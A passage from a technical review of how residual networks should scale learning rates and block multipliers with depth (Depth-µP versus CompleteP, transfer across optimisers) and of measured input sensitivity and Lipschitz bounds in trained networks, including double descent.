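| 1, 0 (multiplier 1/L) | Shifts significantly, apparently upwards | Worse than Depth-µP |
| No depth scaling | Shifts even more | Gets worse at large depth, even with the best rate |

Without depth scaling, the networks with 512 and 1,024 blocks failed to train because of numerical problems. The 1/L multiplier result matters most for the theory because training is stable and the network learns features, yet the best learning rate still changes with depth. Yang and colleagues suggest that larger learning rates help networks using this multiplier move away from the redundant limit.

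They also found that the best multiplier constant a converged as depth increased under Depth-µP, and that the learning rate still transferred when they added layer normalisation to networks with absolute-value activations. All these comparisons use training loss, so they do not show which rule generalises best.

To test diversity directly, Yang and colleagues measured the distance between layers' features after 1,000 training steps. Under Depth-µP, this distance grew roughly like √ε at every depth. With the 1/L multiplier, the growth moved from √ε towards ε as the networks got deeper, as predicted. The growth under Depth-µP also became slightly steeper with depth, which the theory does not predict and which remains unexplained.

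### Which parts are proved?

Yang and colleagues prove the classification for linear residual networks trained with SGD. They also prove that the quantities describing training under Depth-µP converge as depth grows through powers of two. In numerical tests, 64-layer linear networks approached the predicted infinite-width values as they widened, and the predicted values themselves converged quickly as depth increased from 16 to 512 layers.

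For nonlinear networks, Yang and colleagues call their results claims and support them with heuristic arguments, which would need further technical conditions to become proofs. There is also no theorem that the best limit makes the best settings transfer. They infer this from the classification, and the evidence is experimental.

Yao and colleagues supply part of the missing proof. They prove that Depth-µP training converges to a limit with an error of order 1/L for nonlinear networks that apply the activation function first and are trained with SGD on one example at a time. The proof relies on assumptions that rule out degenerate cases. On CIFAR-10, the measured error was consistent with 1/L + 1/n both at initialisation and after 30 passes through the data, which suggests that depth and width can go to infinity in either order.

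This differs markedly from plain networks, where L/n controls how much sensitivity varies between random draws. A simple calculation suggests why. In a linear residual network with a multiplier of 1/√L, each block adds about 4/(Ln) to the variance of the logarithm of the squared signal, so L blocks add about 4/n in total, regardless of depth.

The backward pass reuses the forward weights, which creates the correction described earlier, in which WWᵀz contains a copy of z. Yao and colleagues argue that in each block this correction is of order 1/L², while the main effect of the update is of order 1/L, so the correction disappears in a very deep network. This conclusion is harder to accept than their others because the two effects have the same order in Yang and colleagues' calculation for linear networks.

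The size of the gradient supports Yang and colleagues' warning that assuming independence leads to wrong predictions. One example is a linear network with a = 1, features and rescaled output weights of typical size 1, and a loss that changes at rate 1 with the output. If only the blocks train, a small first step changes the output by about eη, or 2.72η. Treating the backward weights as independent gives (e − 1)η, or 1.72η, at any large depth. Both results are of order one, so the exponents of Depth-µP are the same either way.

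### Transfer in convolutional networks and vision transformers

Bordelon, Noci and colleagues (2023), in *Depthwise Hyperparameter Transfer in Residual Networks*, arrived at the same combination of µP and a 1/√L multiplier by a different route. They tested it on architectures closer to those in use:

- **Convolutional networks without normalisation.** After 20 passes through CIFAR-10, the best learning rate transferred across width but not depth under µP alone. Adding the 1/√L multiplier made it transfer across both.
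- **Residual networks with normalisation.** Batch or layer normalisation helped somewhat by itself, but transfer was more reliable with the multiplier as well.
- **Vision transformers trained with Adam.** Learning rates transferred well on Tiny ImageNet even without the multiplier, as long as the networks had layer normalisation. But the benefit of extra depth levelled off in those networks, while networks with the multiplier kept improving more consistently.

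Momentum, regularisation strength and learning-rate schedules also transferred in their experiments. Most runs lasted only 10 to 20 passes through the data. Their convolutional networks put the activation function before the weights, and they reported that performance seemed to improve steadily with size. This is further evidence that this order does not always waste depth.

Their theory uses dynamical mean field theory, a technique from physics that, like Tensor Programs, follows averages over units. They describe its derivations as rigorous by the standards of physics rather than those of formal proof. To test convergence, they used the average output of networks with width 512 and depth 128 as a stand-in for the infinite network. After 250 training steps, the error of wide networks fell roughly as 1/L, where L is the depth, while width limited the accuracy of narrow networks.

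Bordelon and colleagues argue that settings transfer because networks of different sizes approximate the same limit. Yang and colleagues reply that a limit is not enough, even one with feature learning. Their finding that the best learning rate drifts with depth under the 1/L multiplier is a good counterexample. Bordelon and colleagues also leave open why settings transfer between networks whose losses and predictions still differ.

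The effect of omitting depth scaling is clearest in linear networks. In *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025), the best learning rate changed by several orders of magnitude with depth when the multiplier was 1, but hardly changed when it was 1.25/√L.

### How far must features move to reduce the loss?

Chizat and Netrapalli (2024), in *The Feature Speed Formula*, derive scaling rules without taking an infinite limit first. Let b be the derivative of the loss with respect to a layer's features, and consider a very small training step. By the chain rule, the part of the loss reduction that comes from changing the weights up to that layer is

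D = (distance the features move) × |b| × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the features' movement and −b, the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For gradient descent, D is also the sum over those layers of the learning rate times the squared gradient. Rearranging gives the feature speed formula:

distance the features move = D / (|b| cos θ).

It holds for any architecture at any point in training. For a given reduction in the loss, features move further if the backward signal is weak or they move in an inefficient direction. Chizat and Netrapalli call the typical change per feature, divided by D, the sensitivity of the features.

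At fixed depth, the formula reproduces the difference between lazy training and µP. The entries of b have size 1/√n under NTP and 1/n under µP. If cos θ is about 1 in both cases, features therefore move √n times as far under µP for the same reduction in the loss.

Depth has its effect through cos θ, which depends on how evenly the layer-to-layer Jacobians stretch different directions. The features move by −Kb, where the matrix K is built from the derivatives of the features with respect to the earlier weights. In a wide random network, cos θ is the average eigenvalue of K divided by the root-mean-square eigenvalue. It is 1 if K stretches all directions equally, and 0.1 if K stretches 1 per cent of directions equally and maps the rest to zero. This is one concrete reason why dynamical isometry helps training.

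In a plain ReLU network at He initialisation, the Jacobians become more uneven with depth and cos θ falls like 1/√L. At 100 layers it is about 0.1, ignoring constants, so the features have to move ten times as far to reduce the loss by the same amount as they would in the ideal direction. If µP's learning rates are chosen to keep feature movement at order one, each step therefore reduces the loss by only about 1/√L. Chizat and Netrapalli correct this by making the initial output weights √L times larger and adjusting the learning rates, but they add that deep plain ReLU networks still have fundamental flaws, such as the merging of inputs.

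In a linear residual network with a multiplier of order 1/√L or smaller, cos θ stays of order one at any depth. The proof covers only initialisation and a single input, but simulations with ReLU gave similar results.

The formula also yields the learning rate for SGD. With multiplier β, the squared gradient of each block is about β² under µP. For L blocks to reduce the loss by order one between them, ηLβ² must be of order one, so

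η = Θ(1/(β²L)).

The learning rate is constant when β = 1/√L, as in Depth-µP, and of order L when β = 1/L. Every pair of β and learning rate that the formula gives satisfies α + γ = 1, so the formula recovers that condition. It gives no reason to prefer 1/√L to 1/L, but feature diversity does.

That case is still disputed. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) describes transfer across depth as uncontested for the exponent α = 1 and unsettled for every other exponent, but Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results are evidence against transfer at α = 1 for one-layer blocks. Much of the disagreement is about what is inside a block. According to Zheng and colleagues, a 1/√L multiplier is enough for stable feature learning when each block has one layer, but settings do not transfer reliably in practical architectures such as transformers, whose blocks have several layers.

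## What changes when each residual block has several layers, as in a transformer?

Depth-µP suits residual blocks with a single weight matrix, but few modern networks have such simple blocks. Each transformer layer has two residual blocks: a feed-forward block, with two weight matrices and an activation function between them, and an attention block, with four matrices. In the paper that introduced Depth-µP, Yang and colleagues showed that no scaling rule in the family they studied can keep all of Depth-µP's advantages once a block has two or more layers. In response, most later work shrinks the block multiplier from 1/√L to 1/L, which loses the feature diversity that Depth-µP preserves.

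### The term that disappears

Take a linear block that multiplies its input by W₁ and then by W₂:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + L^(−α) W₂W₁hₗ₋₁.

When a training step changes both matrices, their product becomes

(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁) = W₂W₁ + ΔW₂W₁ + W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ΔW₁.

The two middle terms are the effects of changing one matrix at a time. The joint term, ΔW₂ΔW₁, appears only when both change, and it matters only if the changes are large. Suppose both weights are single numbers equal to 1. If both rise by 1, the product rises from 1 to 4, and the joint term accounts for a third of the increase. If both rise by 0.1, the product rises to 1.21, and the joint term accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.21 increase.

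To keep the features stable, the size of the updates relative to the initial weights has to scale like L^(α−1). With 100 blocks, leaving out constant factors, the contributions to the final features add up as follows:

| Exponent α | Initial weights | Each layer's update alone | Both updates jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3/4 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The contributions of the initial weights and the joint term multiply to 1/√L in every row, so at a given depth one can grow only if the other shrinks. With an exponent strictly between 1/2 and 1, both contributions go to zero as depth goes to infinity, which is why the debate is about whether to use 1/2 or 1.

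At α = 1/2, the two layers' updates add instead of multiplying, so each block is nearly linear in its own weight changes, as with one-layer blocks. The network as a whole still learns features. Yang and colleagues argue that replacing every block in a very deep network with its linear approximation would give the same performance.

Using separate learning rates for the two layers does not solve the problem. For the joint term to remain significant as depth grows, at least one matrix must change by as much as its initial size. If W₁ does, W₂ΔW₁h is as large as the block's initial output. These contributions point in similar directions across blocks, so their sum is about L × L^(−α). The sum stays bounded only if α is at least 1, but then the effect of the blocks' initial randomness vanishes as depth grows.

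Zheng and colleagues derived a condition that leads to the same conclusion in one line. Write a for the block multiplier and measure matrices by how much they can increase the RMS size of a vector. Then

(a‖ΔW₂‖‖W₁‖) × (a‖W₂‖‖ΔW₁‖) = (a‖W₂‖‖W₁‖) × (a‖ΔW₂‖‖ΔW₁‖).

Each factor on the left must be of order 1/L for the separate updates to sum to order one across the L blocks. For the joint term to be of order 1/L as well, the initial contribution a‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ must be too. If the initial contribution is of order 1/√L, the joint term is only of order L^(−3/2) per block. The identity holds however one divides the scaling among multipliers, initial weights and learning rates.

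With one matrix per block there is no joint term, and the same analysis allows any multiplier of order 1/√L or smaller. A 1/L multiplier also preserves all the joint terms in blocks with three or more layers, so those blocks need no further rule. At α = 1/2 these joint terms fade even faster. For example, with three layers and 100 blocks, the term involving all three updates totals only about 0.01.

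Zheng and colleagues rule out α = 1/2 because they start from the principle that every update term should contribute as much as stability allows. Their derivation does not show that a 1/√L multiplier makes transformers unstable.

### Evidence from images and web text

Yang and colleagues looked for the fading joint term in residual networks with two layers per block, trained on CIFAR-10 with Adam. They mapped the loss over many combinations of learning rate and block multiplier. With 2 blocks, doubling the learning rate and dividing the multiplier by four had little effect on the loss, as expected if the joint term dominated, since it is proportional to the multiplier times the square of the learning rate. With 1,024 blocks, halving the multiplier was enough to offset a doubled learning rate, as expected if the two layers' updates simply add. Networks with 32 blocks fell in between.

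The best combination also changed as the number of blocks increased from 32 to 1,024. Yang and colleagues concluded that no rule for these two settings could transfer them reliably. A rule can shift the band of good combinations but cannot change its slope.

They also compared two-layer blocks with one-layer blocks in networks with the same total number of layers, choosing the best settings for each. The two-layer blocks did worse. Training for 38,000 steps instead of 11,000 helped them catch up in ReLU networks without normalisation, but not in networks with absolute-value activations and layer normalisation. This comparison is weaker evidence for the mechanism than the change in slope, because the networks with two-layer blocks also had half as many skip connections.

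For transformers, Yang and colleagues used Megatron, Nvidia's software for training large language models, on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each run covered about 4 billion tokens in 3,900 steps. The results depended on when they measured them:

- Early in training, deeper models did worse than shallower ones. By the end they did better.
- Midway through, the best learning rate was about the same at every depth. By the end, it fell roughly like 1/√L.
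- The highest learning rate at which training still worked followed 1/√L more closely at both points.

The block multiplier had little effect, probably because each block in a pre-norm transformer depends only on the direction of the running sum. Once the blocks' outputs dominate the sum, multiplying them all by the same constant changes only its length.

Yang and colleagues thought 1/√L scaling might be useful for transformers but would be brittle, since even a change in training time could make it less effective. They suggested measuring how the best learning rate changes with depth instead of relying on a formula. They also suspected that their analysis left out some important setting, just as tuning one global learning rate under standard parametrization (SP) ignores that each layer needs a different rate.

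### CompleteP

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the main case for α = 1 in *Don't be lazy*, and they call their rule CompleteP. Two of its three criteria, stable features at initialisation and maximal updates in every block, allow any α from 1/2 to 1, as Yang and colleagues had found. Only α = 1 also meets the third, complete feature learning, which requires that no layer become a linear function of any subset of the weights as the network grows, unless it was already linear in them.

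Dey and colleagues offer this third criterion as a heuristic explanation of their results and do not prove that it makes settings transfer. They reason that the best settings for a shallow network depend on the joint terms, so those settings are no longer best for a deeper network if the joint terms fade with depth.

In practice, one tunes a shallow model and then adjusts its settings by the ratio r of the new depth to the old. With AdamW, the rules for the residual blocks are:

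| Setting | α = 1/2 | α = 1 (CompleteP) |
|---|---|---|
| Block multiplier | Divide by √r | Divide by r |
| Learning rates, including those for biases and normalisation layers | Divide by √r | Keep |
| Adam's ε | Divide by √r | Divide by r |

Adam adds a small constant, ε, to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A smaller multiplier shrinks the gradients, so ε has to shrink with them. Dey and colleagues found that transformers with α = 1/2 trained unstably unless the learning rates for biases and normalisation layers also changed with depth. They made these corrections before comparing the two exponents.

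In the first comparison, they trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. The best learning rate and the best initial weight size changed with depth both under µP without depth scaling and under α = 1/2. Both stayed about the same under α = 1, the only rule under which deeper models consistently improved without retuning. When they trained on more data, at 20 tokens per parameter, the choice of learning rate mattered much less, but α = 1 still gave the lowest losses.

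The largest models had 1.9 billion parameters. Dey and colleagues compared a wide shape with a deep, narrow one and measured the loss on held-out text:

| Shape | µP, no depth scaling | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers, width 1,984 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| 179 layers, width 832 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |

By their estimate, α = 1 needed 11.8 per cent less computation than µP to reach the same loss with 32 layers, and 34.4 per cent less with 179. Setting α = 1/2 was worse than no depth scaling, needing about 20 per cent more computation than µP with 32 layers and 24 per cent more with 179. On downstream tests, the 179-layer models averaged 54.3 per cent with α = 1, 52.0 with µP and 50.1 with α = 1/2.

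These figures reflect how well each rule's settings transferred to deeper models, as well as how good the rule is at its best. Dey and colleagues tuned the learning rate, weight decay and initial weight size on two-layer models, so a rule whose best settings change with depth was at a greater disadvantage in deeper models. The gap would probably be smaller if each rule were retuned at 179 layers. The estimates of computation also come from curves fitted to only three model sizes.

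Designers commonly make a transformer's width about 100 times its number of layers, following an earlier study that used SP. With α = 1, a model whose width was only 12 times its depth came within 1 per cent of the best loss, whereas µP needed a ratio of about 39. Deep, narrow models therefore seemed worse partly because they were trained with settings that did not suit them.

CompleteP seems to do what Yang and colleagues thought impossible. The slope depends on the size of the updates relative to the initial weights. Yang and colleagues' argument about slopes holds if this ratio shrinks for the best updates as depth grows, but under α = 1 the ratio stays constant, so the slope need not change.

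### Other training algorithms

Zheng and colleagues tested the two exponents on GPT-2-style models with widths up to 4,096 and depths up to 256 layers. They trained the hidden matrices with Muon or a variant of it, and most other weights with AdamW. Under α = 1, the best learning rate was nearly the same across depths, but under α = 1/2 it shifted as the models got deeper. The shift also appeared when they added a third linear layer to the end of every attention and feed-forward block, as their theory predicts.

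Standard parametrisation (SP) seemed to transfer across depth fairly well in these tests, but this depended on normalisation. Removing layer normalisation made training under SP unstable, while models with α = 1 trained well even at 256 layers. However, the theory does not guarantee the lowest loss. With another optimiser, Sophia, SP reached a lower loss than α = 1 after learning-rate tuning.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, worked out how learning rates should change with depth for Muon and related algorithms when α = 1. One of these, Shampoo, multiplies the gradient on both sides by inverse powers of matrices that summarise past gradients. A 1/L multiplier makes the gradients L times smaller and the summary matrices L² times smaller. If the two powers add up to e, the learning rate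 must therefore scale like

η ∝ L^(1−2e).

The original version of Shampoo has e = 1/2 and doesn't need adjusting for depth, and neither does Muon. A later version of Shampoo with e = 1 needs a learning rate proportional to 1/L.

In transformers with 3 to 192 layers, these rules gave lower losses than SP when Qiu and colleagues copied the learning rate from the shallowest model to the deeper ones. They did not test α = 1/2, so their results support the 1/L multiplier but do not show that it is better than 1/√L.

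Pot and colleagues compared the exponents α = 1/2 and α = 1 using Scion, a relative of Muon that allows a different measure of update size for each type of layer. Their results conflict with those of Dey and Zheng. In language models trained on web text, the best learning rate transferred across depth with both exponents. For the deepest model, neighbouring learning rates near the optimum gave losses within 0.04 per cent of each other. Transfer was less exact in an image network made only of feed-forward layers. There, small shifts in the best rate changed the deepest model's loss by up to 6.3 per cent with α = 1/2 and by about 0.6 per cent with α = 1.

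Even so, α = 1 gave better language models. Pot and colleagues compared the best loss over all learning rates at each depth, so poor transfer of the learning rate between depths did not affect the comparison. The loss fell consistently with depth only when α = 1. They used one random seed, so small differences may be noise. In a separate test on two-layer blocks, networks with α = 1/2 approached their linear approximation at a rate of about 1/√L, as the theory predicts. Pot and colleagues' proofs cover only one-layer blocks, where the joint term does not exist, so the support for α = 1 with Scion comes from the experiments.

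### Speeding up the first layer

Yao, Wu and Gao (2025), in *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks via Feature Learning Dynamics*, point out that under Depth-µP the output of a block's first layer changes by only about 1/√L, so feature learning inside the block vanishes as depth grows. The second layer still changes the running sum. They propose keeping the 1/√L multiplier and instead changing the first layer's learning rate, which they multiply by √L for SGD.

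They tested this on CIFAR-10 with ReLU networks of width 128. Without the correction, the best learning-rate constant was about 0.5 for 3 blocks and about 1 for 6 or 9 blocks. With it, the best value was 0.5 at all three depths. In a 64-block network, the correction also lowered the training and test losses and raised accuracy.

The correction makes ΔW₁ as large as W₁. Yang and colleagues' argument implies that this should eventually make a network with a 1/√L multiplier unstable. In a linear block trained with SGD, ΔW₁ is proportional to W₂ᵀghᵀ, where g is the backward signal. The product W₂ΔW₁h therefore contains W₂W₂ᵀg, which includes a full copy of g. Neighbouring blocks have nearly the same g, so the copies add up to a change of order √L.

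An analysis that treats the backward weights as independent of the forward ones removes this copy, so it does not show the instability. Yao and colleagues prove that this simplification is valid in the limit for one-layer blocks, but their proof does not cover two-layer blocks with the faster learning rate. Their experiments do not rule out the instability either, because √L is only 8 at 64 blocks and a modest learning rate could offset a factor of that size. If the argument is right, the best learning rate should start to fall in much deeper networks.

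### Diversity or full use of every layer

Yang and colleagues choose a multiplier of 1/√L because it preserves the blocks' initial randomness, while Dey and colleagues choose 1/L because it keeps every layer learning nonlinearly. A block with only one layer has no joint terms between layers to lose, and 1/√L did better in Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with such blocks. With several layers per block, 1/L has mostly done better in experiments on language models.

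This pattern suggests that joint updates matter more to a transformer than the randomness of its initial blocks. Under α = 1/2, increasing the depth from 2 layers to 128 makes the joint terms eight times smaller relative to the separate updates, and Dey and colleagues found that the best learning rate changed. Under α = 1, the same increase makes the initial random contributions eight times smaller, but the best learning rate did not change. The evidence is indirect because they compared losses and learning rates and did not measure feature diversity.

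The starting depth may also explain some of the conflicting results. Under α = 1/2, going from 12 layers to 48 only halves the joint terms, which may be too little to shift the best learning rate noticeably. A rule can therefore appear to transfer when depth increases fourfold but fail when it increases 64-fold.

Both arguments concern infinitely deep networks, so it matters how closely real ones follow the limit. Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, answers this for α = 1. For two-layer feed-forward blocks with M hidden units each and D features in the running sum, the network's output after a fixed number of training steps differs from the limit by at most about

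1/L + √(D/(LM)).

The first part is the error from approximating a smooth curve with L separate steps. The second comes from the random initial weights. It depends on LM, the total number of hidden units across all blocks, so depth can make up for narrow blocks. If D stays fixed, even blocks with a single hidden unit approach the limit as the network gets deeper. With M = 4D, as in many transformers, and 100 blocks, the two parts are 0.01 and 0.05, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that training clips large gradients. Small experiments matched the predicted rates.

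Chizat also notes that in this limit, before training, a network's blocks together barely change the vector passed forward through them or the gradients passed back. Sensitivity to the input at initialisation therefore comes almost entirely from the input and output layers, and is a poor predictor of how sensitive the trained network will be.

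## How sensitive are trained networks of different width and depth, when measured?

Training makes a network far more sensitive to its input, by an amount that depends on the network's width and depth. Khromov and Singh measured this in plain, convolutional and residual networks and in vision transformers. Once a network was wide enough to fit its training data, widening it further usually made it less sensitive. Adding layers to plain networks made them more sensitive.

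### Three measurements

Khromov and Singh tracked the two bounds on the Lipschitz constant described earlier. The lower bound is the largest Jacobian norm over the training examples, and the upper bound is the product of the layers' norms. They also tracked the average Jacobian norm, which describes a typical example and can be far below the largest. A residual block whose correction has Lipschitz constant C contributes a factor of C + 1 to the upper bound. Vision transformers have no upper bound of this kind because of their attention layers.

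The upper bound takes little compute but gives almost no information about a deep network's sensitivity. In ResNet50, a 50-layer image network, it was near 10²⁷ even before training on ImageNet. The gap between the upper and lower bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude.

The lower bound is more informative but takes a lot of computation. Each Jacobian for ImageNet has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, and computing one for each of the 1.2 million training images takes nearly as much computation as training the network. Khromov and Singh therefore used 200,000 images. In the smaller ResNet18, the maximum over a sample of that size was on average about 10 per cent lower than the maximum over the full training set.

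To see how far the lower bound might fall below the true value, they blended every pair of the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms in ResNet18. The norms at the blends were less than twice those at the original images. In six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, altering the training images with an adversarial attack raised the maximum norm by less than 5 per cent, and in some networks lowered it. These searches stayed close to real images, so inputs elsewhere could still have much larger norms. But for inputs that resemble the data, the true value is probably near the lower bound.

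### How sensitivity grows during training

The clearest measurements come from ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with SGD and cross-entropy loss on MNIST1D. This dataset has 4,000 training examples in ten classes, each a list of 40 numbers. From the start of training to the end, the bounds grew by these factors:

| Width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 63 | 66 |
| 65,536 | 40 | 10 |

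Khromov and Singh conclude that even an extremely wide network ends up far from its initial state. The 40-fold rise in the lower bound does not prove this by itself, because a lazy network also changes its outputs by order one, and its slopes change with them, even though its features barely move. The upper bound is better evidence. It is the product of the spectral norms of two weight matrices, so its tenfold rise means that at least one norm more than tripled, and lazy training hardly changes these norms. The upper bound probably grew less in the wider network partly because it started higher, since its initial value under SP scales like √n.

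After a fast early phase, growth slowed and roughly followed a power of the training time t. At width 256, the lower bound grew like t^0.46, so doubling the training time raised it by about 38 per cent. ResNet50's lower bound had a similar exponent over the last 30 of its 90 passes through the data, but its upper bound grew like t^7.32. By these fits, the lower bound rose by about 22 per cent over those passes and the upper bound about 20-fold. The product of 50 layer norms grows about 18-fold if each norm grows by 6 per cent.

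Cross-entropy loss explains some of the growth. A network that already classifies every example correctly can still reduce this loss by scaling up its outputs, which scales up the Jacobian too. But sensitivity also grew in networks trained with squared loss, which does not keep falling as the outputs grow.

Khromov and Singh also derive a bound that grows in proportion to the number of training steps. The derivation limits how far apart the outputs for any two inputs can be, but not the slope between two inputs that are very close together, so it does not really bound the Lipschitz constant.

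Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, models the growth of the upper bound as a random process with two sources of steady change:

- **The average gradient.** A step raises a layer's norm if it strengthens the direction that the layer already stretches most.
- **Gradient noise.** Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, and these random differences raise the norm on average. A vector of length 1 shows why. A push of 0.1 at right angles makes its length about 1.005, whichever way the push points.

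The model tracked the measured upper bound closely in a five-layer convolutional network, with and without several forms of regularisation. The average gradient mattered most, and the noise term was typically about a tenth as large. The noise also makes the bound vary between runs, though this variation should shrink as batch size grows. In practice, changing the order of the batches made almost no difference to the bound.

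In Luo's longest run, the network trained on CIFAR-10 for 344,370 steps. By the end, it classified 99.996 per cent of the training images correctly, and the upper bound was still rising slowly. Luo argues that the bound grows without limit, but the argument is incomplete because the gradient noise fades in one term as the loss approaches zero and persists in another. If the noise fades fast enough, the total growth it causes is finite. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review by Luo and colleagues, still describes the evolution of Lipschitz continuity during training as an open problem.

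### Width and double descent

As a network gets wider, its test error often falls, rises, then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the network fits every training example. With cross-entropy loss, the network reaches this threshold when it has roughly as many weights as there are training examples.

Input sensitivity also peaks near this threshold. Khromov and Singh give these lower bounds for convolutional networks trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, using one random seed:

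| Channels in the first layer | Weights | Largest Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,000 | 148 |
| 7 | 19,000 | 634 |
| 10 | 39,000 | 756 |
| 20 | 153,000 | 172 |
| 30 | 343,000 | 124 |
| 40 | 609,000 | 106 |

The network with 40 channels has about 16 times as many weights as the one with 10 but is a seventh as sensitive. In the main experiment, on CIFAR-100 images sorted into 20 classes, all three measurements rose and fell with the test loss. Those results are averages over four seeds.

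Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, independently found the same pattern in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers. They measured sensitivity as the root-mean-square Jacobian norm over the training examples, which is closer to an average than a worst case. The pattern also held for test images and random noise in the convolutional and residual networks, so it is not confined to inputs the network has memorised.

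The usual explanation is that a network at the threshold has barely enough weights to fit the data. Few of the functions it can represent pass through every training point, and those few may have to bend sharply. A wider network can represent many functions that fit the same points, and gradient descent tends to find a smooth one.

Gamba and colleagues tracked sensitivity over training, and their results fit this account:

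- **Narrow networks** could not fit all the data. Their error and sensitivity soon levelled off.
- **Networks near the threshold** fitted the data only after very long training, and their sensitivity kept rising as they did so.
- **Wide networks** fitted the data quickly. After that, their sensitivity rose only slowly.

The difference in sensitivity between widths therefore depends partly on how long the networks train. Stopping early would remove much of the peak, because the networks near the threshold become highly sensitive late in training.

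### Two attempts to explain the peak

Gamba and colleagues connect sensitivity to the input with sensitivity to the weights. Take a network with one output, and let g be the derivative of the output with respect to the first layer's pre-activations. The gradient for the first layer's weights is gxᵀ, which has size |g||x|. The gradient for the input is W₁ᵀg, which has size at most ‖W₁‖|g|. So

input sensitivity ≤ (‖W₁‖ / |x|) × (size of the output's weight gradient).

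With squared loss and a perfect fit, the average squared weight gradient of the output equals the total curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights change. A network in a flat region of the loss must therefore be insensitive to its input if ‖W₁‖ is not too large. SGD can settle at a minimum only if the largest curvature there is at most 2/η, so a higher learning rate η should favour less sensitive networks.

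Measured curvature peaked near the interpolation threshold. But the networks were trained with cross-entropy loss, and the curvature of that loss also shrinks as a network becomes more confident, no matter how steep the network is. So some of the low curvature in wide networks may reflect their confidence.

Gamba and colleagues also found that the weights of wide networks moved less during training, relative to their initial size. They suggest that this keeps the whole function simple. However, they measure movement with the Frobenius norm, and by that measure an update with the same effect on the features is smaller relative to the initial weights in a wider network. This could explain the fall beyond the threshold, but not the rise before it.

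Khromov and Singh instead link sensitivity to test error. If one trains the same network from many random seeds, part of the test error comes from disagreement between the resulting networks. They proved that this part, the variance, is at most

3(C̄² + C²) × (mean squared length of the inputs) + a constant,

where C² is the average squared Lipschitz constant of the individual networks and C̄ is the Lipschitz constant of their average. In their test on MNIST1D with squared loss, variance produced nearly all of the double descent. The bound was far above the measured variance but had a similar shape. It shows that a low Lipschitz constant limits disagreement between networks. It does not show that a high one causes disagreement.

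The plain networks trained on MNIST1D with cross-entropy loss were an exception to the pattern. At very large widths, their upper bound and test loss both rose again. Khromov and Singh suggest a link to triple descent, a second peak that some theories predict for much larger networks. A simpler possible explanation for the rise in the upper bound is that, under SP, it already grows with width before training.

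### Depth has the opposite effect

To measure the effect of depth, Khromov and Singh trained plain ReLU networks of width 64 with one to five hidden layers on MNIST1D. Beyond two hidden layers, sensitivity after training rose roughly as a power of depth. The exponent was 2.03 for the lower bound, 1.19 for the average and 3.33 for the upper bound. Going from two hidden layers to five, the fitted curves change by these factors:

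| Measurement | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 0.10 | 6.4 |
| Average | 0.07 | 3.0 |
| Upper bound | 1.3 | 21 |

The deeper networks started out much less sensitive than the shallow ones and ended up much more sensitive. The factor by which training increased the lower bound was about 65 times larger with five hidden layers than with two. Khromov and Singh attribute this to feature learning, which measurements at initialisation would miss. Compounding probably also contributes, because if training enlarges every layer's weights, a deeper network multiplies more enlarged layers together.

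The fall before training probably reflects small initial weights. It corresponds to χ ≈ 0.18 per layer, close to the 1/6 that the default settings would produce in PyTorch, the software they used. With He initialisation (χ = 1), most of this fall should disappear.

Beyond the interpolation threshold of about 4,000 weights, adding weights through width usually lowered sensitivity, but adding them through depth raised it. The networks with two to five hidden layers were all above this threshold, with between 7,296 and 19,584 weights. The network with one hidden layer had 3,200 weights, which puts it near the peak of double descent and may be why sensitivity rises with depth only from two layers onward.

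This evidence is much weaker than that on width. Four depths are too few to tell a power law from exponential growth, and all the networks had the same width and learning rate. They also had no skip connections or normalisation, so the result may not carry over to residual networks, where each block adds only a small part of the running sum.

### Labels, data and training methods

Wrong labels can raise or lower sensitivity. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of various widths on CIFAR-10, shuffling anywhere from none to all of the labels. At a fixed width, sensitivity rose with the share of shuffled labels and then fell. While a network can still memorise the wrong labels, its output has to change more sharply with the input to fit them. When there are too many to memorise, the best option is to predict nearly the same thing for every input, which brings sensitivity close to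 zero. Sensitivity peaked at a higher share of shuffled labels in wider networks. The widest networks fitted even random labels more smoothly than narrower ones.

Luo instead found that the upper bound fell steadily as label noise increased in a plain network trained on handwritten digits. Luo's explanation assumes that the effects of random labels on the average gradient cancel out. That is reasonable early in training, but it fails once the network starts to memorise wrong labels, because each one then shifts the gradient in a consistent direction. The two experiments also used different measurements, so their results do not necessarily conflict.

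Several other choices affect sensitivity, according to Khromov and Singh:

- **Amount of data.** The lower bound grew like the number of training examples to the power 0.37. By that fit, going from 100 examples to 4,000 roughly quadruples it.
- **Loss.** Squared loss gave slightly lower sensitivity than cross-entropy. Converting the cross-entropy network's outputs to probabilities reduced its sensitivity dramatically, so a comparison of losses depends on which output one measures.
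- **Training algorithm.** Adam produced much more sensitive networks than SGD, even when each had finished training. It also moved the weights much further.
- **Regularisation.** Stronger dropout and weight decay both lowered sensitivity in a 20-layer residual network.

Comparing two networks of different sizes can therefore mislead if the larger one also trained for longer, on more data or with a different algorithm. Larger models usually differ in at least one of these ways.

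### Language models and Yang's scaling rules

Nearly all of these measurements come from small networks that classify images or short signals. The closest evidence on language comes from Gamba and colleagues, who varied the width of eight-layer translation transformers and measured how fast the loss, rather than the output, changed with the input. This rate also peaked near the interpolation threshold.

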